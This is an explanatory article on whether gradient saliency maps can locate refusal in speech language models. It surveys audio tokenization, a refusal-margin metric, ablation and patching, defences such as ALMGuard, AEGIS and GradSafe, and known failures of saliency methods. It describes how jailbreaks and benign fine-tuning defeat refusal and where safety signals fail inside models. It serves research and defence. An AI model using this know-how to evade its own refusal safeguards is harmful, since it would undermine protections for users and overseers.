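# Using adversarial gradients to locate refusal in speech models

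## How a speech model hears a request and refuses it

A speech model, also called an audio language model, is a language model that accepts speech as well as text. It can usually reply to a spoken question without a separate program transcribing it first. Like text chatbots, most speech models refuse some requests, typically those whose answers would help someone do harm. Developers train the model to refuse rather than writing a rule into its code, so they can't look up which part of the network produces this behaviour.

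Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, has several ways of searching for where a speech model refuses a request. One of them starts from the input. It uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the sound at each instant of a recording would shift the model towards or away from refusal. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) reports that most of this sensitivity falls on a small share of the audio. Whether that concentration shows where the refusal itself happens depends on how a request travels through the model and on what it means to locate a refusal.

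### From sound to audio tokens

Suppose someone takes three seconds to ask, "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" The recording is a list of air-pressure readings. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a rate of 16,000 readings a second for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, so at that rate the recording contains 48,000 numbers.

Software first turns the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does. The software then takes the logarithm of each energy. For the lock question, the spectrogram has about 300 columns of 128 numbers.

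The audio encoder, a neural network usually first trained for speech recognition, takes the spectrogram as input. Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder started as Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. *Voxtral* (2025), which introduced two open speech models from Mistral, describes a similar encoder. Convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring columns) halve the number of spectrogram columns, leaving 50 vectors per second. Self-attention layers then update each vector using the others. A projector converts the encoder's output into a form that the language backbone, the system's main text model, can process. In Voxtral, the projector first merges every four vectors into one. Projectors are small. Voxtral Mini's has 25 million parameters, compared with 640 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the backbone, and the one in *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) is a simple two-layer network.

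The projector outputs a sequence of audio tokens, one per time step. Each is a continuous vector, 2,048 numbers long in the audio model of the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), and the backbone processes it in the same way as the vectors that represent pieces of written words. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) instead uses "audio token" for one of 2,048 discrete codes in the model's vocabulary, which the model can both take in and output. Research on refusal in speech models has mostly dealt with continuous audio tokens.

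An audio token corresponds to a short stretch of the waveform, and that stretch has been getting longer. It is about 40 milliseconds in Qwen2.5-Omni, 80 in Qwen3-Omni (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), and 160 in Qwen3.5-Omni (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reaches 160, but by grouping discrete codes into patches. The lock question therefore becomes 75 audio tokens in the oldest of the three Qwen models and about 19 in the newest. If the word "lock" lasts 300 milliseconds, it spans seven or eight tokens in the oldest and two in the newest. Any method that scores audio tokens is limited to that resolution. Voxtral's encoder also pads every recording to a multiple of 30 seconds, so only 150 of the 1,500 vectors it produces for the lock question cover speech.

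Each vector also corresponds only loosely to its own moment in the audio, because neighbouring vectors share sound from the start. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) calculated in *Stride-k Subsampling* that each vector leaving Whisper's convolutions draws on about 65 milliseconds of audio, although the vectors are only 20 milliseconds apart. Self-attention then brings in information from much further away. In each layer, the new vector for a time step includes a weighted sum of the vectors for all the time steps it can attend to, with weights that depend on the content of those vectors (*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, 2023). After many layers, the token at "lock" may hold information from "neighbour's", and vice versa.

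How far this mixing can reach depends on the encoder's design. Voxtral's encoder attends across a full 30-second chunk. Qwen2.5-Omni's works in two-second blocks, so the first and last words of the lock question are not mixed until they reach the backbone. Cho and colleagues measured how similar nearby vectors are. Before the attention layers, similarity fell steadily with distance; after them, it fell sharply over the first two steps and then levelled off. They interpret this as the encoder spreading information over a wider neighbourhood while keeping a local bias. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) likewise found that later Whisper layers lose fine acoustic detail and reflect longer windows of time. The position of an audio token is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to which sound it represents.

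Some designs lack even this loose link. In *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025), Lu, Chen and colleagues use a connecting module called a Q-Former, a set of learned query vectors that can each gather information from anywhere in the recording, so none of its outputs belongs to one fixed stretch of sound. Their model can also place a written transcript next to the audio. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), some of Google's Gemma models have no separate acoustic encoder and project the raw waveform straight into the backbone. In that paper's own test, the same approach with a frozen language model produced fluent text unrelated to the recording, with a word error rate near 94 percent.

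### A refusal learned from text

Lu and colleagues note that most speech models join a pre-trained audio model to a text language model. The text model has usually had its safety training before audio is connected to it. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ask whether the refusal of a spoken request then comes from the speech front end or from the text model, which already refuses written requests.

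Developers differ in how much of the original text model they preserve. The DeSTA2.5-Audio team froze the backbone and trained only the connecting module, so any refusal behaviour stored in the backbone's weights remains. The Qwen team initialised Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone from the text model Qwen2.5, froze it while the audio parts learned to match it, and then trained everything together. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team used the model's answer to the written version of a query as the training target for the spoken version. Where the written answer is a refusal, this would presumably teach the model to refuse the spoken query too. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that the models they examined inherited their refusal of spoken requests from text training, and that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

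Refusal often carries over from text to speech, but not always. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, gave ten models the same 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech in a neutral voice. Two models refused at nearly the same rate in both forms: Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse 1.92 percent of the written requests and 0.38 percent of the spoken ones, and DeSTA2.5-Audio failed to refuse 2.69 and 2.88 percent. The failure rate rose from 0.96 percent in text to 6.92 percent in speech for Qwen2-Audio, and from 19.81 to 82.69 percent for SALMONN 7B. The researchers identified refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I am sorry", so they counted confused or irrelevant replies as failures to refuse. When they had GPT-4o judge the content instead, it rated 34.23 percent of SALMONN's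 replies to neutral speech as unsafe, against 23.65 percent in text, a much smaller gap than phrase matching produced.

### The refusal margin

Studying refusal inside a network requires a number that measures how strongly the model tends towards refusal. This number is usually based on the first word of the reply.

The backbone is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-Omni. At each position in the prompt, it keeps a vector that every layer adds to, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the last position, the model converts the finished vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. These logits determine the probability of each possible first token of the reply. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, found that models retrieve the audio information they need at this last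 position, just before they answer.

Refusals tend to begin alike. Foo and Lee fixed two short lists in advance, one of refusal openers (including "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately") and one of compliance openers (including "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly"). If $R$ and $C$ are the two lists and $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the refusal margin for an input $x$ is

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}.$$

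Each half of the margin is a log-sum-exp, a kind of soft maximum in which the largest logit on the list contributes most but the others still count. If two refusal openers have logits 3 and 2 and two compliance openers have logits 1 and 0, the refusal half is $\log(e^3 + e^2) \approx 3.31$, the compliance half is $\log(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, and the margin is their difference, 2.0. Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the first token is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to come from the refusal list as from the compliance list. At a margin of zero, the two are equally likely. For harmful spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee measured an average margin of 6.85, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to one.

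Computing the margin takes a single pass through the model, without generating a written reply. The margin also varies smoothly with the input, which gradient methods require. However, it doesn't measure anything after the first token. On 180 Qwen2.5-Omni outputs, the sign of the margin matched a judgement of the full text 81 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 97 percent where the margin was larger than 3 in either direction, and fell to 70 percent on outputs produced after an intervention inside the network, where margins were close to zero. Foo and Lee ran this check on only one model, and they stress that a first token leaning towards compliance does not guarantee a harmful answer. The margin is therefore good evidence of what the model will do only when it is far from zero.

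### Gradients, ablation and patching

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number the score depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises as that number increases and the others stay fixed. In the toy case, the refusal logit is 3 and the slope of the margin with respect to it is about 0.73, so raising the logit to 3.1 raises the margin by about 0.073. The same calculation can run backwards through the backbone, the projector, the encoder and the spectrogram to the 48,000 readings of the waveform. A jailbreak gradient is the gradient of a score that rises as the model moves from refusing to complying, such as the refusal margin with its sign flipped.

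A slope describes the effect of small changes, so it can be inaccurate for larger ones. If that same logit falls from 3 to 1, the margin drops by 1.0 rather than the 1.46 that the slope predicts.

A saliency method scores the parts of an input by their supposed importance to an output. One example is a gradient map, which is made by squaring the slopes, adding up those within each audio token's stretch of sound (640 readings for a 40-millisecond token), and dividing each sum by the total. The procedure changes nothing in the model, so it doesn't test whether the high-scoring parts are actually important.

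In ablation, the researcher removes a component of the network, or a single direction from its activations, then runs the model again and measures the difference. The direction might be the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ on average. Foo and Lee subtract from each vector its part along the chosen direction, then stretch the remainder back to the original length. If the vector is (3, 4) and the direction is the first axis, subtraction leaves (0, 4) and stretching gives (0, 5). A large drop in the margin means that it depended on what the researcher removed.

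Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Chen and colleagues use three runs: a clean one with the real recording, a corrupted one with silence instead, and a patched one that repeats the corrupted run with some activations replaced by those from the clean run. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 0.45 of the missing 0.6, or 75 percent, so the replacement activations held much of the information needed to produce the right answer.

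### Four meanings of "where"

"Where is refusal?" is at least four questions, and a method can answer one of them without answering the rest.

*Which part of the sound matters?* The answer is a stretch of time. In the lock question, it is plausibly the stretch containing "neighbour's", since a speaker who said "my own" instead would just be locked out. One could check this by changing that stretch and seeing how the margin changes. Even a perfect answer would not identify any layer or component of the network.

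To find which layers carry the information, researchers typically train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. Peng and Nuchged (2026) give a clear example from outside refusal in *Represented but Ignored*. They played four speech models recordings that differed only in tone of voice, such as the same words spoken as a question and as a statement. In eight of eleven combinations of model and contrast, they could identify the correct category from the late layers of the backbone. Yet in seven of the eleven, the models' answers relied less on tone than on the same cue written out in words.

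Finding which component the output depends on requires ablation or patching. When Peng and Nuchged edited the late-layer activations directly, the answers shifted in the predicted direction. The signal could therefore change the output, but in ordinary use its effect was too small.

Most people who ask where a model refuses want to know where it computes the decision, meaning the point at which it turns facts about a request into a verdict. Finding where the refusal depends on a direction does not answer this. If layer 10 computed the verdict and layers 11 to 20 only passed it along, ablating the verdict at layer 15 would abolish the refusal just as thoroughly as ablating it at layer 10. Foo and Lee claim only to have found where the refusal margin depends on a direction. There may also be no single place where the decision is computed, if many layers each contribute a part.

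A gradient map shows how sensitive the refusal margin is to each part of the sound, and strictly speaking only for very small changes. Using the map to locate refusal also assumes that the audio tokens where the gradient peaks reveal which components the margin depends on, or even where the network computes its decision. Those tokens might instead mark the sounds that determine which words the model recognizes, while the decision to refuse is made much later, in a backbone that learned to refuse from text.

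## The case for using gradients to find refusal

*Sparse Tokens Suffice* reports a concentrated jailbreak gradient in all three speech models tested, and suggests building defences around "the parts of audio inputs most responsible for unsafe behavior". "Responsible" is a strong word here, because a gradient measures only how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input. Other work makes a smaller claim. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025), for example, classes a gradient method for written prompts as "sensitivity analysis". The best case for gradient maps rests on this smaller claim. They take little compute and cover the whole recording at once, and researchers can use their peaks to decide where to look first.

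The direct way to find which words a refusal depends on is to hide each word in turn and rerun the model, which is slow. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does this with written requests, replacing one token at a time with a neutral mask and measuring how the model's refusal changes. A request of L tokens takes L + 1 passes through the model. The lock question, at 75 audio tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni, would take 76 passes, and testing its 48,000 readings one at a time would take 48,001. A gradient needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to give a slope for every reading. The researcher also doesn't have to choose what to put in place of a hidden piece of sound (silence, noise, another word), a choice that may affect the result.

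### Making a gradient map

Let $g_i$ be the slope of the refusal margin with respect to the $i$-th reading of the waveform, and let $S_j$ be the set of readings in audio token $j$'s stretch of sound. The token's share in the gradient map is

$$m_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_j} g_i^2}{\sum_{i} g_i^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1. Squaring removes the sign of each slope, so the refusal margin and its negative give the same map. A high share therefore shows that small changes to that stretch matter, but not whether the sound there favours refusal or compliance.

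Suppose we add very faint random noise to a recording, equally strong throughout. The margin will vary slightly from one sample of noise to the next, and the share $m_j$ is the fraction of that variance that comes from the noise in token $j$.

As an invented example, take a 1.6-second recording of "How do I pick a lock?" in a model whose audio tokens last 160 milliseconds. There are ten tokens, each covering 2,560 readings. Say the squared slopes add up as follows, in units that make the total 100:

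| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 48 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

One measure of concentration is the share held by the top few tokens. Here tokens 4 and 7 together hold 78 percent, while two tokens in an even map would hold 20 percent. Another measure is the number of tokens needed to reach 90 percent. Adding token 8 brings the total to 85 percent and adding token 5 brings it to 91, so four of the ten tokens are enough, compared with nine in an even map.

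Part of that concentration comes from squaring the gradient lengths. Token 4's share is 48 times token 1's, but its gradient vector is only about seven times as long. If the map used lengths instead of squares, the same gradients would give the top two tokens 50 percent of the total, and it would take eight tokens to reach 90 percent. So a report that "a few tokens carry most of the gradient" means little without the formula, and figures from studies that use different formulas can't be compared directly.

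### From a peak to a place worth studying

The argument for reading such a map starts from the first-order expansion. For a small change $\delta$ to the recording,

$$G(x + \delta) \approx G(x) + \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i.$$

Small nudges of equal size move the margin most where the slopes are steepest. This follows from ordinary calculus and requires no assumption about refusal.

The first assumption is that refusal depends on only a few places in the request. Work on text partly supports this. *DeShortcut-Align* looks for "refusal-sensitive tokens" that have an outsized effect on whether a model refuses. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) searches harmless prompts for the words that trigger mistaken refusals. *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, by Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, found that safeguard models, which are separate filters placed around a chatbot, often rely too heavily on particular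 keywords and do much worse when the mix of keywords changes. That finding is about filters, though, not the chatbot's own refusals. Some requests are also harmful only as a whole, as when "neighbour's" appears with "pick the lock".

The argument also assumes that if a refusal depends on a word, the slope at that word will be steep. This can fail when the model has recognised the word beyond doubt, because tiny changes to its sound may then have no effect, however much the refusal depends on it. One response is to use integrated gradients, one of the three methods in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. This method adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Saliency methods have other known failures, which the case for gradient maps must also address.

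If refusal depends on only a few places, and that dependence shows up as slope, the gradient should be concentrated in those places. Researchers reason in the other direction, inferring the dependence from a concentrated gradient, but gradients can concentrate for other reasons. *AudioTETRIS* (2026), a method for shortening audio inputs, starts from an old observation in phonetics that speech carries most of its linguistic information near the transitions between sounds. If so, a gradient map might peak at those transitions whatever output the researcher asked about. A peak is therefore more informative about refusal if it is missing from the map for another task, such as translation.

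Even if all its assumptions hold, the argument supports a conclusion about places in the sound, not layers of the backbone. It produces a ranked list of candidates, which should meet at least the modest standard that interventions at the top of the list have more effect than interventions at random places. Three defences have used gradient rankings in practice, and their results are the best evidence that the rankings meet this standard.

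### Choosing frequency bands for a protective signal

In the closest case, *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) defend speech models by adding one fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every incoming recording. They choose the pattern so that the model will refuse manipulated requests it would otherwise answer. They assume that safety-trained speech models contain "safety shortcuts", which are input sensitivities that steer the model towards safe behaviour when triggered.

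A pattern spread over the whole spectrogram would garble ordinary speech, so the researchers use gradients to restrict it. They compute two slopes for each of the 128 frequency bands, averaging absolute values over time. The first slope belongs to a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The second belongs to the transcription loss of Whisper, the speech recogniser. Dividing the first by the second gives the band's score:

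$$s_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 48 bands with the highest scores form a mask, and the pattern may occupy only those bands. Jin and colleagues then fit the pattern on 50 recordings, altered by three kinds of attack. The mask is thus a gradient map over frequency. It is the same for every recording and, because of the averaging, contains nothing about when in a request the sensitive sounds occur.

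Across four models and six kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 41.6 to 14.6 percent. (The 4.6 percent in the paper's abstract is the average for one kind of attack.) The paper's figures average out to a fall from 50.4 to 4.8 percent for the three attacks that tamper with the sound itself, but only from 32.9 to 24.4 percent for the three that work through wording or context. Random noise, which involves no gradients, reduced the first group's rate to 17.6 percent and left the second group's at 33.2 percent. Much of the protection against tampered sound may therefore come from disrupting a fragile manipulation, which almost any added sound would do. Noise can't explain the smaller drop in the second group.

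How much of this is the gradient map's doing? Jin and colleagues ran Qwen2-Audio with and without the mask, against three of the attacks:

| Qwen2-Audio | No defence | Pattern in all 128 bands | Pattern in 48 chosen bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (%) | 70.7 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Word error rate on ordinary speech (%) | 6.85 | 26.85 | 8.70 |
| Answer quality (1–10) | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.69 |

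The mask preserved the model's ability to understand speech, but protection was slightly better without it. The mask was dropped for Qwen2.5-Omni because patterns confined to fewer bands failed against reworded requests, so that model's results do not depend on the gradient ranking.

The paper's appendix has a more favourable result. Against one of the sound-based attacks, a pattern in just 16 bands held the success rate to 12.5 percent, about the same as the 12.7 percent with all 128. This is what we would expect if the map had found the bands that matter, but there is no comparison with 16 randomly chosen bands, which might have worked as well. The omitted bands did matter against an attack that rewords the request, which succeeded 34.9 percent of the time with 48 bands and 27.5 percent with all 128. All of these figures come from single runs.

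*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) credits *ALMGuard* with discovering that models "rely on specific Mel-frequency bins for safety judgments". The method can't show this, because it scores each band by the ratio of its refusal slope to its speech slope. A band can score high because refusal is sensitive to it or because speech recognition is not, so the chosen bands may simply be those that matter least to speech recognition. For example, a band A with a refusal slope of 4 and a speech slope of 8 scores 0.5, while a band B with slopes of 1 and 0.5 scores 2. The mask would choose B, although refusal is four times as sensitive to A.

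Jin and colleagues also found that the top-ranked bands overlap strongly across the four models, and they suggest that the models have similar safety shortcuts. That may be true, but the speech slope comes from Whisper whichever model the mask is for, so some overlap would appear even if the models' refusal slopes had nothing in common.

*ALMGuard* needs only a useful ranking of frequency bands, and would work equally well if no model used those bands to judge a request. Protecting a speech model also doesn't require gradients at the input. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the layers of speech models during successful jailbreaks and found that information about the risk was still present in the middle layers, but that later layers failed to turn it into a refusal. Its defence monitors the middle layers and switches on small trained modules in later layers when it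 detects risk. This cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9 to 0.4 percent across six models, on different tests from *ALMGuard*'s. If jailbreaks succeed even when the middle layers contain information about the risk, the failure they exploit occurs well after the model has processed the frequency bands in its input.

### Earlier uses in text models

Researchers used gradients to study safety in text models before applying them to speech. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects unsafe written prompts using the chat version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. It takes gradients with respect to the network's weights, so the result maps the network rather than the prompt. Of the three, *GradSafe* is therefore the most relevant to the question of which component produces refusal.

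The method pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which shows how each weight would have to change to make that reply more likely. Xie and colleagues reason that for an unsafe prompt, the change has to work against the model's safety training, so different unsafe prompts should produce similar gradients. They divided the weight matrices into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column, and compared the gradients of two unsafe and two safe prompts in each slice. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. They kept the slices where the unsafe prompts' gradients were much more similar to each other than to those of the safe prompts, about 8 percent of the total, and named them "safety-critical parameters". The method classifies a new prompt as unsafe if its gradients in those slices are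 similar enough to the stored gradients from the unsafe prompts.

*GradSafe* used only four example prompts and no further training, yet it detected unsafe prompts better than Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained for that task on roughly 10,000 examples. Both were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. *GradSafe* scored 0.755 against 0.635 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and 0.936 against 0.889 on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look unsafe. Using all the weights instead of the selected slices lowered its ToxicChat score to 0.633.

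In one check, Xie and colleagues swapped in the Llama-2 model from before chat and safety training, and the XSTest score fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the roughly 0.44 expected from random guessing. The pattern in the gradients therefore depends on something the later training added. This is better evidence than anything in *ALMGuard* that gradients can pick up traces of learned refusal. It doesn't show that the selected weights carry out refusal, because the researchers never removed them to see whether the model stopped refusing. The detector can work whether or not they do. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a successor, also warns that comparing the gradients' directions may introduce errors, and it ignores their signs to include a broader set of weights.

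*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) scores each token of a written prompt by the length of a gradient taken with respect to that token's vector. The gradient is of the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Before the model answers, the method shrinks the vectors of the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens, to 0.3 of their original size for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama-2. Hu, Chen and Ho hope that shrinking the tokens a jailbreak relies on will make it less effective.

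Hu and colleagues compared gradient rankings with random choice. Averaged over six attacks on Vicuna, the success rate was 73.0 percent with no defence, 55.0 percent when they shrank a random selection of tokens, and 14.2 percent when they shrank the tokens with the largest gradients. This is the strongest practical result in favour of gradient rankings. On Llama-2, which resisted most of the attacks even without a defence, the figures were 11.5, 3.0 and 1.8 percent, so random choice did nearly as well as gradients.

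However, the ranking seems to pick out tokens that matter in general, not only for compliance with harmful requests. On a benchmark of ordinary questions, a judge preferred undefended Vicuna's answers to a reference model's 77.2 percent of the time. Shrinking random tokens lowered this to 74.3 percent, and shrinking the high-gradient tokens lowered it to 69.8 percent, so the high-gradient tokens mattered more than random ones in harmless prompts too. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reuses the score, with the same kind of affirmative sentence, for a task that doesn't involve refusal: finding false answers that an attacker has planted in a collection of documents.

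In prompts that contained a jailbreak, Hu and colleagues' method highlighted the material the attacker had added. In harmless requests and in plain harmful ones, which a safety-trained model normally refuses, it highlighted words such as "How", "What" and "Please", along with full stops and question marks. The evidence is a handful of printed examples with no count, and phrasing something as a request may well affect whether a model starts its reply with "Sure". But in a written version of the lock question, the method would presumably highlight "How" and the question mark rather than "lock" and "neighbour's", and a researcher who took the highlighted words for the grounds of the refusal would be looking at the wrong words.

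## Why gradient maps can mislead

Maps that highlight "How" but not "lock" are an old kind of problem. By 2017, image recognition researchers were already arguing about whether saliency methods explain a network's output or just produce plausible pictures. Their experiments and proofs give the best reasons to distrust a gradient map of a spoken request. Some of their objections apply to the plain gradient, which gradient maps use, while others apply only to methods invented to fix its flaws. Speech adds another distortion because the encoder works with the logarithm of the sound's power.

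### Important inputs with no slope

The simplest failure needs two inputs and no neural network. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at the point (1, 1). The inputs could stand for two alarming words in a request, either of which is enough for a full-strength refusal. Their sum is 2, well past the cap, so a small change to either one leaves $f$ at 1 and both slopes are zero. Removing $x_1$ altogether gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and removing $x_2$ gives the same. Removing both takes $f$ to 0. The gradient therefore gives no credit to the only two inputs there are, and neither does the slower method of hiding one word at a time.

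A gradient map can make this worse because it divides each slope by the total. Suppose the function is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.01\,x_3$, where the third input has little effect. At (1, 1, 1), only the third input has a nonzero slope, so it gets 100 percent of the map. Yet removing it lowers the output by only 0.01, while removing the other two together lowers it by 1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) offers a repair, integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes on a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (an input that stands for absence) to the real input $x$. Feature $i$ receives

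$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the two-input example with a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and zero after that. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change in $f$. This property, called completeness, always holds. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) deals with flat slopes by instead comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input.

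Saturation inside the encoder or the backbone can distort a map of refusal, because it can flatten the slopes for some words and not others. Saturation at the very end of the network is harmless. Converting the refusal margin into a probability flattens the slopes when the probability is close to 0 or 1, but it multiplies all of them by the same factor, which cancels in the map.

The same difficulty applies to current language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient is a good guide to the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over so large a change, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Their solution is to train the model on text with masked words, so that a missing word is a familiar input. That is useful for building a new model but not for studying an existing one.

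### Maps that barely change when the weights do

A map of a trained network should look different from a map of the same network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They re-initialised the weights of Inception v3, an object-recognition network, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps from each stage with the originals. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

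The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues compare its maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without a trained network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the input value, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several stages of randomization when the signs were ignored. A gradient map also discards the signs, because it squares the slopes. A repeat of this test on speech should therefore use the squared map, since comparing signed slopes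 could make the map look more sensitive to the weights than it is.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded these results. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too, so the two maps can agree even when the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where they knew in advance what a correct map would show. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of categories and ignore the other. The trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both pictures. Guided Backpropagation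 and the plain gradient both passed this test.

Yona and Greenfeld's reply clears Guided Backpropagation of the charge that its maps don't depend on what the network has learned. The plain gradient had already passed the test for this, but its pass is now weaker evidence, because they conclude that the test may be too lenient to separate good methods from bad ones. A short request recorded in a quiet room has the same problem as MNIST, because almost any map will fall on the speech. The audio equivalent of the espresso and baboon example would be a recording that contains a harmful request and an unrelated harmless remark, in random order, so that only one of them can account for the refusal.

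### Moving the zero point

Gradient times input can change sign when the inputs are shifted, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, a model that computes $f(x) = 2x$ has an output of 1 and a slope of 2 when the input is 0.5, so gradient times input is 1. If we subtract 1 from every input and adjust the model to compensate, it computes $2x + 2$, and the same case has an input of −0.5. The output is still 1 and the slope is still 2, but gradient times input is now −1, so the feature appears to lower the output instead of raising it.

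*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the second network's first layer so that both networks always gave the same output. The plain gradient produced identical maps for both, but gradient times input produced different maps, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients produced matching maps, because the value for black shifts along with all the others. But when the researchers shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

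So this problem affects integrated gradients, the repair for saturation, but not the plain gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that integrated gradients is safe as long as any shift or stretch of the input is also applied to the baseline, as when both are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This still leaves open which baseline is right. Kindermans and colleagues note that the effects of that choice are harder to judge in audio, where visual inspection is little help.

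If the baseline is silence, which seems the natural choice for a recording, the straight line from the baseline to the recording consists of quieter copies of it. With 16 equal steps, the quietest copy above silence is only 24 decibels below the original, and a speech model could probably still recognize the words. Nearly all of the change from detecting no speech to recognizing a request would then happen within the first step, where the method takes almost no samples.

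### Same answers, different slopes

Two classifiers can give exactly the same probabilities and have unrelated logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. In the altered network, maps computed from a logit kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

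The refusal margin is safe from this construction. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $g$ to both halves of the margin, so it cancels:

$$\Big(g + \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t}\Big) - \Big(g + \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}\Big) = G(x).$$

A map of the logit for "Sorry" alone would have no such protection.

Srinivas and Fleuret have another construction, which does affect the margin. They add a tiny, rapid ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the model's loss, and one could also add it to the margin. The ripple changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$, but it can change the slope by as much as $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, the margin changes by at most 0.001 while its slope changes by up to 100. The models with and without the ripple would be almost impossible to tell apart by their answers, but their gradient maps could have nothing in common.

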